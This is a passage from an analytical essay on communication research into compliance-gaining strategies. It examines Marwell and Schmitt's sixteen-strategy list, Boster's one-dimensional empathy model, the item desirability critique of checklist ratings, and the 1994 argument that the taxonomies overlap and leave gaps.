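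The same name can also mean different things in different lists. Altruism in the 1967 list means asking the target to comply for the speaker's sake. In the classroom list it means pointing out that compliance will help others, so a teacher who says "Do it for me" is using altruism only in the first sense. Guilt has at least three meanings. Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin used it for telling the target that he will think less of himself if he refuses. According to the tables in Claus, the teachers' version is saying that other people will suffer, while Golish's example is a class telling the instructor that they will do worse if they take the test now. Findings on how often teachers use guilt therefore can't be compared directly with findings on how often students use it.

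Some names from Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list were still in use when Morley (2001), in *The effects of gender, self-esteem, age, and relationship on compliance-gaining strategy selection*, compared men's and women's use of thirteen strategies, including ingratiation, allurement and hinting. Women used allurement more than men did, whether the target was a man or a woman, but use of the other twelve did not differ significantly. Checking that result against Marwell and Schmitt's 1967 list would require deciding which of its strategies count as allurement. Positive expertise and positive esteem both fit, since the reward comes from outside the speaker in the first and from people the target values in the second. Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole had to make many such decisions when they pooled the lists in 1994. They ended up with 64 strategies, which Changing Minds' *Kellerman and Cole's 64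 Compliance-gaining Strategies* describes as an attempt at a full list.

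## How many dimensions lie beneath the sixteen strategies?

By 1977, Marwell and Schmitt had extracted five factors from one set of ratings of the sixteen strategies, and Miller, Boster and their colleagues had extracted eight from another when they analysed their 64 messages individually. In his dissertation that year, Boster rejected both results and argued that a single dimension could account for the ratings.

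Boster objected that factors in such ratings describe differences between persuaders, whereas Marwell and Schmitt had treated theirs as broader categories of message. He argued that, on the correct reading, five factors imply at least 2^5 = 32 types of persuader, since a person can be high or low on each. One type, for example, would readily reward and punish people but never appeal to their commitments. The eight factors would imply 2^8 = 256 types. Yet many researchers, including Marwell and Schmitt, assumed that persuaders are much alike and that their choice of strategies depends on the situation.

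These numbers don't show that the factors are wrong. Psychologists who describe personality with five traits accept the same 32 combinations, and because Marwell and Schmitt's factors correlated, some of the 32 types would be rare. To make his case, Boster had to show how a single difference between people could produce several factors.

### Boster's model

Boster called his account an empathy model because it assumes that persuaders imagine how the target will feel. A father considering a threat to take away the car first predicts how his son will react. Every message i therefore has an expected emotional impact, A_i, on a line from very negative to very positive. The model assumes that all persuaders put the messages in the same order along this line.

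Each persuader p also has an "ethical threshold", T_p, which marks the most unpleasant message they are prepared to use. In the simplest version of the model, a persuader uses any message whose impact is above the threshold and rejects the rest. Anyone willing to use a harsh threat would then be willing to use every milder message too.

Real ratings are less orderly, and Boster gave two reasons. A short message is ambiguous, because "You'll regret it" could be friendly advice or a threat. The persuader is also uncertain about the listener, who may take the same words well one day and badly the next. The persuader therefore perceives an impact of A_i plus a random error, e, and uses the message if A_i + e is greater than T_p, or equivalently, if e is greater than T_p − A_i.

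If the errors follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

probability of use = Φ(A_i − T_p)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of the normal curve that lies below x. When a message's impact equals the persuader's threshold, the difference is 0 and the probability is 0.50. The further the impact rises above the threshold, the closer the probability gets to 1.

Suppose a strict father has a threshold of 0 and a lax father one of −1. Each is considering two messages. The pleasant one, "You'll be proud of yourself if you study", has an impact of 1, and the unpleasant one, "Only a baby would refuse to study", has an impact of −1.

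| | Pleasant message (A = 1) | Unpleasant message (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict father (T = 0)** | Φ(1) = 0.84 | Φ(−1) = 0.16 |
| **Lax father (T = −1)** | Φ(2) = 0.98 | Φ(0) = 0.50 |

The lax father is more likely than the other father to use either message. The model cannot represent a father who is readier than others to insult his son but less ready to praise him. The gap between the two fathers is wider for the unpleasant message (0.34) than for the pleasant one (0.14), because both would almost always use the pleasant one.

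### How one dimension can look like several

We can add a very strict father, with a threshold of 2, and a very lax one, with a threshold of −2. The very strict father would use the pleasant message with a probability of 0.16, compared with 0.84 for the strict father. Neither is likely to use the unpleasant message, so it does little to distinguish them. The very lax father would use the unpleasant message with a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.16 for the strict father, but both would be likely to use the pleasant one.

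School tests work in a similar way. Easy sums separate weak pupils from average ones, and hard sums separate average pupils from strong ones. Scores on two easy sums correlate well because both separate the same pupils. Scores on an easy sum and a hard sum correlate less well, even if both depend only on skill at arithmetic. Boster adapted his model from latent trait theory, which test designers use to place pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale.

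Factor analysis assumes linear relationships between variables. Here the relationship is curved. As thresholds fall, use of the pleasant message rises and levels off before use of the unpleasant message climbs. The resulting correlation between the two is low, and factor analysis accounts for this by adding a second variable. It tends to produce one factor for the positive messages, another for the negative ones and possibly a third for those in between. Test designers call these "difficulty factors", and they can appear even when people differ in only one respect.

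From this, Boster predicted that if he listed the strategies in order of their average rating, neighbours on the list would correlate most strongly, and the correlations would shrink as the strategies got further apart. Statisticians call this pattern a simplex. In a perfect simplex, if neighbours correlate at 0.70, strategies two places apart correlate at 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. Boster expected the ratings to show the general decline, but not to follow the multiplication rule exactly.

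### What the reanalyses found

Boster first checked whether the curves had the predicted shape. In each data set, he ranked the 64 messages by average use, divided them into four groups of sixteen, and plotted how willingness to use each group rose with a person's total score across all the messages. People with below-average totals almost completely rejected the most negative messages, and people with above-average totals accepted nearly all of the most positive ones. This confirms that the conditions for spurious factors were present. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because ratings of very popular or very unpopular messages will bunch up at the ends of a rating scale whatever the reason for their popularity.

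The correlations also declined with distance in both data sets. Boster judged most of the exceptions small enough to be sampling error. The main exception was threat in the data from Miller and colleagues.

His most persuasive result came from reducing the sixteen strategies to two factors. In the 1967 data, the eight most popular strategies all loaded more heavily on one factor, and the eight least popular on the other. Popularity predicted the split better than message content did. Negative expertise, which warns of bad consequences, was grouped with liking and promise, while altruism, which only asks for a favour, was grouped with threat. Scores on the two groups correlated at 0.71, so people more willing to use one group were usually more willing to use the other.

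In the data from Miller and colleagues, debt and altruism moved from the factor for unpopular strategies to the factor for popular ones. Both had risen in the popularity ranking, so the model predicts this change. Threat had risen even further, to about the same average rating as debt, but it stayed with the unpopular strategies, loading 0.73 on their factor and −0.01 on the other. Aversive stimulation, the other strategy that relies on the speaker punishing the target, had almost identical loadings.

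Boster again blamed the wide variety of the threats, which would make their combined score unlike a rating of one message. That is plausible, but a separate willingness to punish people would also explain why threat and aversive stimulation stayed grouped.

Boster had a similar explanation for the eight factors. Miller and colleagues had noticed that messages representing the same strategy often loaded on different factors, and took this as evidence that the situation mattered. Boster thought a mild threat would group with other fairly acceptable messages and a severe threat with other unacceptable ones, whatever the situation. He also thought that 168 respondents were too few for a reliable factor analysis of 64 messages.

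Boster published the argument ten years later with John Hunter, a psychologist who had co-chaired his dissertation committee. They reanalysed data from three studies and concluded that the multidimensional solutions were spurious and that a one-dimensional model fitted. They showed that the relationship between two messages' ratings becomes more curved as their averages move apart, which is why messages with similar averages correlate best. This is a good reason to distrust the original factors, but it doesn't rule out a second, smaller difference between people, since the same ratings can contain both a real factor and a spurious one.

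### Strategies and situations in the model

The sixteen strategies are still useful in the model. Boster treated each one as a stretch of the line, with an average position and a width that depends on how much its messages vary in impact. In the data from Miller and colleagues, a message's strategy accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in average ratings among the 64 messages. This somewhat overstates how much the strategies explain, because sixteen arbitrary groups of four messages would account for about 24 per cent by chance. Still, a researcher who knows only that a message is a moral appeal can guess reasonably well how acceptable people will find it.

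Situations affect the persuader's threshold. Boster suggested that a psychotherapist would have a higher threshold with patients than with friends, while a parole officer might have a lower one with released convicts if he thinks they understand only force. A change in threshold should raise or lower a person's willingness to use every strategy. Boster therefore compared situations by adding up the ratings for all the strategies, whereas Miller and colleagues had tested each strategy separately.

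On this measure, intimacy accounted for 1 per cent of the variation in Miller and colleagues' data, and the length of the relationship for almost none. The particular combination of the two accounted for 8 per cent, but this fell to 4 per cent when Boster left out threat. Differences in wording could explain the remaining 4 per cent, especially since each of the four researchers had written the messages for one situation.

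In the 1967 data, by contrast, students' greater readiness to use the strategies when the target would benefit accounted for 13 per cent of the variation. Boster concluded that people lower their thresholds when they believe they are acting for someone's own good, and gave the Spanish Inquisition as an example. If the strict father's threshold drops from 0 to −1 because he is thinking of his son's future, his probability of using the pleasant message rises only from 0.84 to 0.98, but his probability of using the insult triples, from 0.16 to 0.50.

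### Does the dimension measure emotional impact?

Boster inferred the impact of each message from how willing people were to use it. Nobody asked the respondents how they expected the target to feel, or any targets how they felt. The ratings can therefore support the idea that messages fall along one line, but they can't establish that the line represents emotional impact. People might also be more willing to use a message because they think it works, or because it is easier to say.

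The averages from 1967 give some reason to doubt the emotional explanation. Students were more willing to warn Dick that poor grades would keep him out of college than to promise him a bigger allowance. They are very unlikely to have expected the warning to please him more. They may have thought it was more likely to work, or that parents shouldn't have to pay their children to study. The model leaves out such considerations and assumes that the choice of message depends entirely on the target's expected reaction. It also assumes that a persuader will always try the more pleasant of two messages first, although a father who has already tried being pleasant five times has a good reason to try something else.

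Boster looked for evidence of the threshold outside the ratings. He used an earlier study, carried out with Edmund Kaminski and Steven McDermott, in which 138 people rated sixteen messages in each of six situations and completed a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. People with low thresholds should be more Machiavellian, but the correlation with total willingness to use the messages was only 0.18. When Boster divided the questionnaire into three parts, willingness correlated at 0.35 with a cynical view of human nature, but hardly at all with approval of lying or with distrust of people's goodness. He suggested that cynics expect others to be unscrupulous and feel they have to act the same way. The correlation with approval of lying may be weak because the list of strategies has no category for deceit.

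The correlation of 0.35 could also come partly from the way people answer questionnaires. People scored as cynical by agreeing with statements such as "Anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble." To score highly on the other two parts, they had to disagree with statements such as "Honesty is the best policy in all cases." Someone who tends to agree with any statement would therefore appear cynical, and would probably also say yes to many of the messages. Marwell and Schmitt had suspected a similar effect in their own ratings.

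### Do later data fit one dimension?

Koper's *Communication Apprehension and Unwillingness to Communicate as Predictors of Compliance-Gaining Strategy Selection* describes two studies by Michael Roloff and Edwin Barnicott. In the 1978 study, highly Machiavellian people were more willing to use both friendly techniques and psychological force. In the 1979 study, dogmatic people, who think rigidly and defer to authority, were more willing to use every type of strategy. Either a lower threshold for using any strategy or a habit of giving high ratings would produce both results.

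Koper's own results were less favourable to the empathy model. He asked 282 students how they would persuade a roommate to do a fair share of the housework, with one message for each of the sixteen strategies. He expected the model to produce a ranking from friendly strategies down to hostile ones. Instead, promise and pre-giving were among the least popular, slightly below threat, while negative expertise was the third most popular. Koper concluded that the ranking cast doubt on the model's value.

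The low ranking of promises does not clearly contradict the model's claim that people prefer messages with a more positive impact. A roommate might find the offer of a reward for cleaning the bathroom patronizing. Because each strategy had only one message, a clumsy promise could also have lowered that strategy's rank. However, if defenders can explain any ranking this way, the model no longer predicts anything. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure each message's expected impact separately and then see whether it predicts the ratings.

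Another of Koper's results is harder to reconcile with a single threshold. Students who found communication unrewarding were more willing to use threat and moral appeal, but less willing to use altruism and positive expertise. In Boster's model, anything that lowers a person's threshold makes them more willing to use all four. This attitude accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in each strategy, and Koper tested enough relationships for a few to appear by chance. But the pattern matched his prediction that people who dislike communicating would favour antisocial strategies over prosocial ones.

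### What a single score leaves out

The number of dimensions affects how researchers score their questionnaires. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* distinguishes three approaches: analysing each message separately, grouping the messages by factor, or adding all the ratings into one total. If Boster is right, the total is the best measure, because it combines many imprecise ratings of the same thing. A single total also avoids giving different names to factors that differ only in how popular their messages are.

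But a total can't reveal the kind of difference Koper found. If one student would offer a roommate money but never make a threat, and another would do the reverse, their totals could be identical. The one-dimensional model attributes the second student's choices to random error, and a researcher who records only totals can't find out whether many people are like that.

A total also doesn't measure the content of the messages. Two messages can be equally acceptable to persuaders and still give the target different reasons to comply, as when a father appeals to his son's pride or offers him cash. Boster's original objection applies to his own result. One factor in people's ratings can't establish that there is only one kind of message, just as five factors can't establish that there are five.

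Boster accepted that the categories needed separate work and called for a logical analysis of what the sixteen strategies mean. For instance, he thought negative expertise and negative esteem were both types of threat, so the list contained overlapping concepts. He also noticed that its two forms of altercasting apply only when the speaker wants the target to do something. The definitions don't cover a father who tries to get his son to stop smoking by saying that a mature person wouldn't smoke.

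## Do choices from a checklist show what people would say?

All the ratings that Boster reanalysed came from the selection procedure, in which people rate ready-made messages. These ratings don't commit people to anything, so a father can mark "definitely would not use" beside a threat to take away the car and still make the threat later. Burleson, Wilson and colleagues (1988), in *Item Desirability Effects in Compliance-Gaining Research*, considered the problem serious enough to advise researchers to give up strategy checklists. Researchers had used the selection procedure far more often than the construction procedure, in which people compose their own messages, so the advice cast doubt on most of the field's findings.

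### The item desirability effect

Burleson and his colleagues argued that checklist ratings are much less sensitive to differences between situations and between people than composed messages are. They attributed this to the item desirability effect, a form of social desirability bias in which people rate a message by how acceptable it looks rather than by whether they would say it.

Suppose a student's roommate never washes the dishes. Given the message "Only a slob would live like this" on a checklist, she may reject it because it is obviously rude. If a researcher instead asks her to write down what she would say, she may write something just as rude, because she is no longer judging an insult someone has shown her.

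This bias would hide some differences between situations. If people find an explanation acceptable and an insult unacceptable whoever the target is, they will rate the explanation high and the insult low in every situation, even if they regularly insult their brothers and explain themselves politely to strangers. Ratings could still differ between situations when acceptability does. For example, most people think it more acceptable to scold their own child than a neighbour's.

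In seven studies, Burleson and colleagues tested two checklists for social desirability bias: Marwell and Schmitt's deductive list of sixteen strategies, and Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's inductive list of fourteen, drawn from people's own messages. Ratings of how socially appropriate the strategies were accurately predicted how likely people said they were to use them. The likelihood ratings also had relatively poor reliability, meaning they contained a good deal of random error. Asking people to construct their own messages was much less open to social desirability bias than asking them to select strategies from a list. Both lists had the same problem, so drawing strategies from real messages does not prevent the bias if researchers then present them as a checklist.

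### Bias or good manners?

Appropriateness may predict the ratings because it also influences what people say. People who think threats are inappropriate, for example, may in fact make fewer of them. To show that the ratings are biased, researchers need evidence that they differ from what people say.

The comparison with composed messages partly addresses this. If good manners shaped ratings and messages equally, both should follow appropriateness about equally closely, and they didn't. But someone writing a message for a researcher has more time to choose a flattering answer than someone talking to a roommate, so the construction procedure reduces the bias but may not remove it.

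It also matters whether a researcher wants to compare strategies or people. Suppose two students rate three messages from 1 to 6, where 6 means "definitely would use":

| | Explanation | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First student** | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| **Second student** | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Both students put the three messages in the same order, and appropriateness could fully explain that order. It would not explain why the first student is two points more willing to use each one. A checklist might therefore be a poor guide to which strategies are common but still identify the people most willing to pressure others.

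Poor reliability also threatens that second use, though adding up many ratings helps. Boster reported coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistent the items in a total are with one another, for two halves of the 1967 list. It was 0.86 for the eight less popular strategies and 0.83 for the eight more popular ones, which most researchers would accept. But each half combines 32 ratings. An alpha of 0.86 across eight strategies requires an average correlation between them of only about 0.43, so a total can be fairly reliable even when its parts are not. A reliable total can also be misleading, as when a person always gives the respectable answer.

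The result also suggests another interpretation of Boster's single dimension. He took it to be the emotional impact that persuaders expect a message to have, but the ratings would look much the same if the dimension were how socially appropriate the message is. Social appropriateness better explains why students in 1967 preferred warning Dick about college to promising him a bigger allowance, since the warning is a respectable thing for a father to say.

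Boster, Hunter and Seibold each replied in the next volume of the same journal. All three had a stake, as Boster and Seibold had helped write the 1977 questionnaire and Hunter had reanalysed checklist ratings with Boster. Hunter called his reply "Failure of the Social Desirability Response Set Hypothesis". A response set is a habit of the respondent, such as wanting to look good whatever the question. Item desirability is a property of the message, so it needs a separate test. If people who crave approval rated threats no differently from anyone else, that would count against a response set, but everyone could still be giving threats low ratings because threats look bad. Burleson and Wilson answered the three replies with "On the Continued Undesirability of Item Desirability", a title that suggests they hadn't changed their minds.

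### The same dispute about teachers

The debate then turned to the classroom checklist of twenty-two techniques, where answers could be compared with better evidence than other ratings. Teachers had reported frequent use of only seven of the original eighteen techniques, mostly the encouraging ones. Replying to criticisms from Kearney and Plax, two of the checklist's creators, Waltman and Burleson (1997) maintained in *The reality of item desirability and heuristic processing in bat ratings* that existing data show teachers do rely on "negative", or power-assertive, discipline.

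If they are right, the teachers' ratings follow appropriateness and also give a wrong picture of what happens in class. Waltman and Burleson attributed the pattern to heuristic processing, or answering by a rule of thumb. A teacher who applies the rule "good teachers encourage their pupils" can complete the checklist without recalling any lesson. This account doesn't require anyone to lie, and it seems plausible for a long list of short phrases. But their paper is a brief rebuttal in a continuing dispute, and the case depends on matching what teachers do in class to the techniques on the checklist. A raised voice, for example, is power-assertive but may not fit any of the twenty-two techniques.

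### Does the method of scoring matter?

A checklist could also fail because researchers score the answers in the wrong way. *Compliance-Gaining Message-Selection* tested the three usual scoring methods: by message, by factor and by total. Two studies compared the scores with how people actually tried to gain compliance, and only one method showed any correspondence.

That result implies that the ratings contain some information about behaviour, so it is less damaging to checklists than the advice to abandon them. But it weakens the published research as a whole. Researchers had used all three methods, so many of their findings must rest on scores with no demonstrated connection to what people say.

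All three methods ignore the order in which people try strategies. In controlled interviews that drew out persuaders' messages to a target who refused, the persuaders gradually shifted towards negative sanctions. After their first attempt, they used these sanctions more against targets who had been well disposed to them. A checklist doesn't capture this shift, so a student who marks a threat as unlikely may be right about her first request to the roommate but still make a threat by her fourth.

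### Why situations seemed to matter so little

*Situational influences on the selection of compliance-gaining messages* found that seven dimensions of the situation had few effects, all of them small. Either people say much the same things whatever the situation, or the measure is too insensitive to detect the changes, as Burleson and his colleagues complained. Participants in the second study recalled a real attempt, so they didn't have to imagine how they would behave in a made-up situation. But the study still relied on self-report, and people can remember their own conduct more kindly than it deserves. Weak effects in both studies are therefore poor evidence that situations are unimportant.

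Checklist answers sometimes reflect the effects of the situation. *The Impact of Situational Dimensions on Compliance-Resisting Strategies* (O'Hair, Cody and O'Hair, 1991) studied how people refuse requests, using both composed messages and preference ratings. The two methods showed similar effects of the situation on negotiation, justification and positive identity management, which roughly means refusing while preserving a good image of the people involved. For example, both methods found more positive identity management in intimate situations than in others.

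This is the best evidence here against rejecting all ratings, though it concerns resisting compliance rather than gaining it and covers only some of the strategies. It may also be an easy case. People think they should be considerate when they turn down a friend, and they probably are, so ratings based on what they think they should do would match ratings based on what they actually do. A harder test would be a situation in which people behave worse than they think they should.

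### New situation, new wording

Boster found a flaw in the design of the 1967 and 1977 questionnaires that honest, careful answers could not fix. Each questionnaire had only one message per strategy in each situation, so the wording changed whenever the situation did. The effects of wording and situation were therefore confounded, and no analysis of the ratings can fully separate them.

Boster's figures allow a rough estimate of how much trouble this can cause. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings of messages for the same strategy in the 1977 data typically had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. If all of that spread came from the wording, the difference between two messages would have a standard deviation of about 16 points (11.5 × √2). A strategy could easily look 16 points more acceptable in one situation than in another even if the situation made no difference. With five messages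 for each situation, that standard deviation would fall to about 7 points.

But the 11.5 points are ambiguous, because the four messages for each strategy came from four different situations. Some of the spread may be a real effect of the situation, as Miller and his colleagues believed. The estimate is also very rough for any one strategy. By Boster's formula for four messages, if the estimated standard deviation is 11.5, the true one could be anywhere between about 7 and 42.

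The risk is greater for some strategies than for others. Any convincing message about esteem tells the target that other people will think more of him, so two writers will probably produce similar ones. Promises can vary far more, and Boster's examples range from a sister's offer of a hug to a genie's offer of a kingdom. He estimated an average standard deviation of 16 points for promise, threat and altruism, compared with about 12 for the other thirteen strategies. He thought the real gap was larger, because one team of writers may produce only mild threats and another only severe ones.

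Using the same words in every situation solves the problem only for some messages, because the situation can change what the words mean. "I'd really appreciate it" suits both a car dealer and a partner, but "Then I'm leaving" is ordinary haggling in a showroom and much more serious in a marriage. It is better to have several people write several messages for each strategy in each situation. Researchers can then measure how much the wording matters and compare it with the effect of the situation. This makes the questionnaire long, since with five messages for each of sixteen strategies in each of four situations, respondents would have 320 messages to rate.

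The construction procedure avoids this confounding because researchers measure the wording too. If people write milder threats to their partners than to car dealers, the difference shows how they adapt to the target.

### What this means for the categories

The criticisms of the selection procedure weaken any claim about how often people use a strategy if the claim rests only on ratings. This includes the 1967 finding that students preferred the positive version of every pair. The preference may be real, but students who wanted to give acceptable answers would have produced the same result, so checklist ratings can't establish it.

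Inaccurate ratings wouldn't invalidate the categories. A threat is different from a promise even if people understate how often they threaten others, just as a survey in which drinkers understate their drinking doesn't show that beer and wine are the same thing. By the same reasoning, the ratings never supported the categories.

Researchers who follow the advice to use composed messages depend more on the list, because coders then have to apply it. The coders may disagree in ways a checklist would never reveal. If the student writes to her roommate, "I've cleaned up after you all week, and you know you hate living in a mess," one coder might record debt, for the week of cleaning, while another might record positive self-feeling, negative expertise or both.

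## Why did critics in 1994 call the lists incoherent and incomplete?

Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole blamed the lists, rather than careless coders, for disagreements over how to classify a message. In *Classifying Compliance Gaining Messages: Taxonomic Disorder and Strategic Confusion* (*Communication Theory*, 1994), they argued that the typologies produced since 1967 had overlapping categories that followed no common principle and left out strategies people use.

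Kellermann and Cole pooled the existing lists. According to Changing Minds, a website for practitioners, they found over 820 strategies in the academic literature and reduced them to 64. The site misspells Kellermann's name and gives the wrong volume number for the article, so its count may also be wrong.

That ratio doesn't prove disorder, because pooling fifty identical lists of sixteen strategies would produce 800 entries and no confusion. Lists are hard to merge because their categories don't line up. Altruism, for example, means helping the speaker in one list and helping other people in another. Someone merging the two has to rely on the definitions and examples, and guess where these are vague.

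Disagreement between lists also doesn't show that any single list is faulty. Showing that requires testing a list on its own. Marwell and Schmitt's sixteen strategies are a good choice because so many later lists kept or renamed them.

### How many principles do the sixteen follow?

Eight of the sixteen strategies point to a consequence for the target. They differ in where the consequence comes from and in whether it is good or bad, so they fit neatly into a grid:

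| Source of the consequence | Good, if the target complies | Bad, if the target doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker** | Promise | Threat |
| **"The nature of things"** | Positive expertise | Negative expertise |
| **The target's own feelings** | Positive self-feeling | Negative self-feeling |
| **People the target values** | Positive esteem | Negative esteem |

This half of the list is about as orderly as Parsons's scheme, which also crossed two variables. If Marwell and Schmitt had included only this half, critics would have had little reason to call the list disorderly.

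The other eight strategies do not fit the grid. Marwell and Schmitt defined liking by the speaker's manner, and pre-giving and aversive stimulation by what the speaker does to the target before the target complies. Debt depends on past favours, moral appeal on a standard of right and wrong, altruism on the speaker's need, and the two forms of altercasting on what sort of person would comply.

These are all reasonable things to notice about a message, but they are different kinds of features, and one message can have several of them. A father who is charming all through dinner and then offers his son a bigger allowance has used both liking and promise. Liking can accompany nearly every other strategy on the list, because a father can say almost anything pleasantly.

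Liking also depends on the speaker's purpose, because friendliness counts as liking only if the speaker means it to gain compliance. Suppose the father is cheerful at breakfast and brings up homework at lunch. He may have been cheerful to make his request more likely to succeed, or he may just have slept well, and a coder can't tell which from a transcript. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe has argued that defining kinds of message by their effects impedes progress, and that researchers should define them by their intrinsic features instead. Marwell and Schmitt defined liking by an intended effect rather than an actual one, but the coder's difficulty is similar, because neither the intention nor the effect is in the speaker's words.

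### Which overlaps can a rule settle?

Boster's example of an overlap, "Your friends would be proud of you if you did well in math", fits two categories in the grid, positive esteem and positive expertise. Positive expertise covers rewards that come from "the nature of things", and that phrase doesn't exclude rewards from other people. Marwell and Schmitt's own example of positive expertise also depends on other people, since a college has to admit Dick and an employer has to hire him.

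Researchers could settle this case by adding a rule that a consequence counts as expertise only if it doesn't come from the speaker, the target's feelings or the opinion of people the target values. The friends' pride would then always count as esteem. Expertise would become a category for whatever is left over, but coders could apply it.

The boundary between promise and positive esteem needs a similar rule. In Marwell and Schmitt's example of positive esteem, the father tells Dick that the whole family will be very proud of him. The father belongs to the family, so he is partly offering his own approval, and the example also fits promise, which is a reward from the speaker. A rule that approval always counts as esteem, whoever gives it, would separate the two.

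If all the overlaps were like these, Boster's description of them in 1977 as "at least minor problems" would be about right. However, overlaps between the grid and the rest of the list are harder to remove:

- "Everyone will think you're childish if you don't study" predicts a bad opinion from others, which is negative esteem, and says that refusing is what a childish person does, which is negative altercasting.
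- "After all we've saved for your education, it would be wrong to waste it" is both debt and moral appeal.
- "I've just raised your allowance, so you owe me some studying" is both pre-giving and debt, and the same money counts towards each.

Breaking the messages into smaller units doesn't help, because the same words fit the definitions of both debt and moral appeal. A researcher could get coders to agree by ruling that debt takes priority, but the study would then report fewer moral appeals than one with the opposite rule, even if people had said the same things. The rule for expertise and esteem follows from a distinction between sources of consequences, but nothing in the definitions of debt and moral appeal suggests which should come first.

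Researchers could also let coders record both strategies. This keeps all the information, but researchers could no longer claim that the categories are mutually exclusive, and the percentages for the sixteen strategies would add up to more than 100.

### What overlap does to the results

Overlap causes fewer problems in a selection procedure, because researchers can write clear cases and avoid borderline ones. In the 1967 survey, the average ratings for positive expertise and positive esteem differed by about 1.6 points on the six-point scale. Students evidently saw the messages Marwell and Schmitt wrote for the two strategies as different, even though one message could fit both definitions.

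In a construction procedure, overlap can reverse a finding. Suppose two coders sort 100 messages. Ten fit only positive esteem, ten fit only positive expertise, twenty fit both, and sixty belong to other strategies. The first coder habitually puts the doubtful messages under esteem, and the second puts them under expertise:

| | Positive esteem | Positive expertise | Other strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
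| **First coder** | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| **Second coder** | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The first coder would report that people appeal to esteem three times as often as to expertise, and the second would report the reverse. Yet they agree on 80 of the 100 messages. If we treat the other strategies as one category, chance agreement is (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.6), or 0.42. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.66, which is well above chance. A reader who saw only kappa could not tell that the main result depended on which coder did the work.

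### Messages with no category

Completeness needs a different test, which is to take ordinary messages and look for a strategy that covers each one. Here are six things Dick's father might say about homework, with the closest of the sixteen strategies:

| Message | Closest strategy | Why it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Please go and do your maths." | Altruism | The father doesn't say that he needs it or ask for a favour. |
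| "Because I'm your father." | Moral appeal | He claims a right to be obeyed, but doesn't call refusal immoral. |
| "Isn't there a test on Friday?" | Negative expertise | He mentions no penalty. |
| "All right, just do the first page." | Promise | He makes the task smaller and offers no reward. |
| "Do it for your sister. She copies everything you do." | Altruism | The sister benefits, not the speaker. |
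| "You multiplied where you should have divided, so do number six again." | Positive expertise | He gives a reason, but it isn't a reward. |

A coder could stretch the list to cover some of these. "Because I'm your father" may hint at punishment, and the question about Friday's test may be a warning. But the coder would have to guess what the father meant, and another coder might guess differently.

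The missing category for authority is surprising in a deductive list, because French and Raven had named legitimate power as one of their five bases of power in 1959. A parent who says "because I say so" is a familiar example of this kind of power.

Marwell and Schmitt could defend leaving out the plain request. They define pre-giving as rewarding the target "before requesting compliance", and their definition of liking also mentions a request. They seem to have assumed that every attempt contains a request and that a strategy is whatever the speaker adds to it. On that view, a father who only asks has used no strategy, and the list is right to leave out the plain request.

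This is consistent, but it causes trouble for anyone who wants to know how people gain compliance. Suppose researchers collect 100 messages that people wrote to friends and 100 that they wrote to strangers:

| | Plain request | Promise | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To friends** | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| **To strangers** | 10 | 60 | 30 |

People behave very differently in the two situations. They mostly just ask friends, but they usually offer strangers something or threaten them. If the list has no category for requests and the researchers set those messages aside, promises make up two thirds of the remaining messages in both groups (20 of 30 and 60 of 90), and threats make up one third. The researchers would conclude that people treat friends and strangers the same way. A checklist without a plain request has the same problem, since respondents can't say that they would simply ask.

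### Arguments and lies

The sixteen strategies cover arguments about what the target will gain or lose, such as that good grades lead to good jobs, but many arguments concern something else. A juror who urges another to acquit because the fingerprints belong to someone else is arguing that a not guilty verdict is correct, not that the other juror will gain or lose by it. Similarly, a student who asks for a higher mark because the examiner added up the points wrongly is arguing that the higher mark is correct. Either could add a moral appeal, but the argument works without one.

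A researcher who used only the sixteen strategies would find people offering rewards, calling in debts and making each other feel guilty, but would rarely find them showing that a request is justified, partly because of this gap in the list.

Deception was also missing, although researchers were studying it as a strategy by 1990, when James Neuliep and Marifran Mattson published *The Use of Deception as a Compliance-Gaining Strategy*. Lying falls within "the wide range of compliance-gaining behaviors" that Marwell and Schmitt set out to cover.

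Adding deceit as a seventeenth strategy would make the list more complete but less coherent. It would create new overlaps, because a speaker can use almost any of the other sixteen dishonestly. For example, a father who invents a college that rejects anyone with a C in maths would be using both negative expertise and deceit.

A plain request is easier to add, because a category limited to messages that only ask can't overlap with the others. An appeal to authority is somewhere in between, since "I'm your father, and it's wrong to disobey me" would also be a moral appeal. So the two criticisms are connected, but researchers can sometimes fix one fault without causing the other.

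Later researchers are partly to blame for the gaps. Marwell and Schmitt called their list preliminary, so it could reasonably have gaps, but other researchers treated it as finished and spent the next decade asking people to rate the same sixteen strategies.

### The defence from eleven new situations

The main evidence for the list's breadth dates from seventeen years before Kellermann and Cole's article. Boster called the list's "generative power" unquestioned because researchers had by then found suitable messages for all sixteen strategies in eleven new situations, at least 176 messages in total.

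That is a respectable record, and some lists would have done worse. Kipnis and his colleagues, for example, included upward appeal, which means taking a request to the target's superiors. It would be hard to write such a message for a father and son.

But the exercise tested only whether writers could produce a message for every category, which doesn't show that the categories cover every message people use. A list containing only promise and threat would also pass, because a competent writer could produce both for each of the eleven situations, but it would leave out most of what people say. A shorter list would pass more easily, because the writers would have fewer messages to produce.

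Researchers could measure how serious a list's gaps are by having coders sort people's own messages, with "none of these" as an option, and calculating the proportion left over. If coders found a category for every one of 300 randomly chosen messages, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 in 100 messages of that kind lacked one. The result would apply only to the kind of message sampled, so researchers could learn little from notes between roommates about how well the list covers hostage negotiations.

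Falbo, and later Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin, came close to such a test. They made lists from people's own accounts and messages, and these lists included strategies missing from the 1967 list. But they didn't count what the 1967 list missed, so their results don't give a percentage.

### Is the list of 64 any better?

Pooling the lists should fill many of the gaps. Other lists already had categories for direct requests, deceit and appeals to authority, so a careful merger would keep them. But a merger can't supply a strategy that every earlier researcher missed, and researchers who had read one another's work may well have missed the same things.

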